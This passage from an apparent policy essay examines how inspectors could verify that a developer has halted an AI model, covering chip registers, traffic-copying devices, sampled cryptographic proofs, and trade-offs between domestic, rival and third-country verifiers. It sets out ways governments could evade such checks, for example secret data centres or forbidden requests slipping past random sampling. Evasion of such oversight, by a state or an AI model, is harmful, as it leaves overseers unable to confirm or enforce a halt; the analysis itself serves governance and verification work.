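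The first two methods are also very hard to build. Current AI chips probably couldn't resist an attacker with a state's resources, and the best traffic-copying devices would need redesigned networking hardware. Replacing 4 million H100-class chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Grants for research on one promising family of devices came to $4.1 million in 2024. Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. They think a state could probably evade the technical methods until research has advanced much further.

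*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives more of the work to international inspectors. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote it in November 2024. They picture the American and Chinese governments checking each other, each willing to spend billions on cheating. Private data centre operators would keep registers of their chips and the work the chips do, and the inspectors would compare these with what they found on site.

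The table gives their estimates of how long some of the measures would take to prepare.

| Measure | Who would carry it out | Time to prepare | Use in checking a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Data centre operators, reporting to a central regulator | Under 1 year | A list of places where the model could run |
| Counting chips on site | International inspectors | Under 1 year | Testing whether the list is right for each building |
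| Watching everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Both sides jointly | Under 2 years | Checking that chips haven't moved elsewhere |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | International inspectors | Under 1 year | Learning of a hidden service from staff |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Servers that exchange messages with the chips | 2 to 4 years | Checking locations without entering buildings |
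| Proof that two machines run the same model | Sealed areas inside chips, with an inspector comparing results | 1 to 4 years | Identifying the model |

These estimates assume strong political support, and two years later there is still no international inspectorate for AI. The quickest measures are counting chips and questioning people. Identifying which model is running would take longer, although checking that a single model has been halted depends on it.

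Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor all use of a particular model, because the verifier has to know about every copy. Their most promising solution is to keep the weights in a few closely watched data centres, secure enough that even the developer's own staff could not take them out. This would make a halt much easier to check, but the developer would have to adopt these measures before releasing the model. Fable 5 was already available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft when the government ordered its suspension.

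In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (June 2026), MIRI's Naci Cankaya makes the harsher assumption that each government colludes with all its domestic companies, both to break the agreement and to steal the other side's secrets. Cankaya doubts that either side would trust commercial vendors to resist a foreign government, let alone their own.

The two sides don't have to trust any chip in common. The verifier owns the devices that copy a data centre's traffic, but the data centre's owner can recompute everything they send out to make sure they leak nothing else. Both sides rerun random samples of the work inside the data centre, each on its own machines, and the results have to match. Guards and inspectors protect the equipment, and the owner may insist on inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another.

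This design suits a halt quite well. One of Cankaya's sample rules would require developers to get each model onto an approved list before using it, even internally. The two sides would halt a model by removing it from the list. Checking whether a running model is on the list requires no judgement, unlike deciding whether someone is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

Random checks can't eliminate forbidden requests, though. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day with a fairly small model. If another 100 chips only produced cryptographic proofs for a random sample of requests, a day without a failed proof would give 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. That could still be almost 4.8 million forbidden requests a day, enough to serve a few favoured customers.

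The system also covers only the data centres that the verifier knows about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that a government could build other data centres in secret. Cankaya agreed and called the problem very important, but said it was outside the paper's scope and more political than technical.

Private firms would mainly build the equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is testing traffic-copying devices on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Among other things, it hopes to make it possible to prove that a set of chips is serving a specific model that has passed certain tests, which is close to what checking a halt would require. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded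 team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

Neither Amodo nor Cankaya forecasts when the tools will be ready. Cankaya's design target is installation that takes weeks or months and costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1%. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimates that checks on AI in data centres could be possible "within a few years" with a serious effort. That would require purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.

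A treaty might not require its inspectors to check whether an AI service has stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a MIRI draft, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and dangerous research but keep current AI applications available. Its inspectors would track chips to find forbidden training. They could know where nearly all the chips were and still not know which models customers were using.

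### Whose inspectors

The two developers could accept a verifier from the halting firm's own country, from the rival's, or from a third country. They could also use a team from each side and require both teams to sign. The table compares the risks.

| Verifier | Confirming a false halt | Accusing an honest firm | Leaking secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the halting firm's country | High | Low | Low |
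| From the rival's country | Low, if it gets full access | High | High |
| From a third country | Medium | Low | Medium |
| One team from each side, both signing | Low, unless both governments want the halt to look real | Low, but disagreement is likely | High, unless the rival's team works under tight controls |

A domestic verifier is the easiest to arrange. An American auditor wouldn't need an export licence to look at an American developer's machines, and a Chinese auditor checking a Chinese developer would at least be more familiar to the authorities in Beijing. But the rival country would know that a government can most easily order its own country's verifiers to keep quiet.

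Inspectors from the rival country have the best reason to look hard, and there is a precedent for letting them in. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Inspectors reading an AI company's logs would learn much more than those watching a gate, and a model is far easier to steal than a missile. Baker and colleagues point out that the host's staff accompanied nuclear inspectors everywhere. For AI, they suggest that inspectors test data only on guarded computers and that the host limit what information leaves.

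A rival that wants to restart its own model could benefit from falsely accusing the other side. It might not have to lie, because a failed check can have an innocent cause, such as a software bug or a random hardware error. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. The two sides would need to test the system first to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and agree on how to investigate a mismatch until they could attribute it to error or cheating.

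A verifier from a third country has less reason to accuse either side falsely. Companies and states may also find it easier to believe that it isn't there to steal from them, according to Baker and colleagues, but it could take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence services. Such help matters, because the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audits by people as one of four routes to verification, and notes that they need some access and trust. A third country that needs both American chips and Chinese trade would find it hard to accuse either government. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

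Requiring signatures from both the home country's team and the rival's protects best against false assurance, but it leaves more honest halts unconfirmed. Suppose, for illustration, that the two teams err independently. If the home team would wrongly clear a cheating developer 50% of the time and the rival's team 10%, both would clear it only 5% of the time. If the home team would decline to sign for an honest developer 2% of the time and the rival's team 20%, then 21.6% of honest halts would go unconfirmed.

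A missing signature shouldn't count as an accusation. The agreement could require a team that alleges a violation to identify a particular request, machine and time for the other team to check. If a team declined to sign without alleging a violation, a third-country inspector could examine only the disputed records, so that fewer people saw the developer's secrets. The two signatures would be much weaker evidence of a halt if both governments were secretly still using the halted models, since each would have a reason to overlook the other's breach.

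### The case for leaving it to governments

Baker and colleagues allow for a third-party verifier, but their assumptions and Cankaya's also support the view that only states can verify a halt. A private company can't consent to inspection on behalf of a government that forbids it. It may also be unable to resist an order from its own government, and it has no spies to find undeclared data centres. If it discovers cheating, it can refuse to sign off, but it can't impose sanctions or restrict exports. Even the IAEA mostly refers apparent violations to states and leaves the response to them.

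This is a convincing argument against relying on private verifiers alone, but a weaker one for excluding them, because much of the evidence comes from companies' records and companies are building the monitoring equipment. Governments could legally authorize inspections and check the verifiers' work, as American regulators check the work of Chinese audit firms, while professional verifiers did the daily inspections.

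Either government might also want its military or intelligence services to keep using a model after the public had lost access to it, especially if the model was good at hacking. Government inspectors who discovered this might stay silent in exchange for a concession on something else. A private auditor with the right to publish would make such a bargain harder to keep secret.

The two developers could begin with checks through public access, which need no treaty, while their governments negotiated the others. A Chinese rival would have trouble testing Claude from China, but an auditor in a country where both companies sell their models could open ordinary accounts with each, send requests every few minutes and publish the results.
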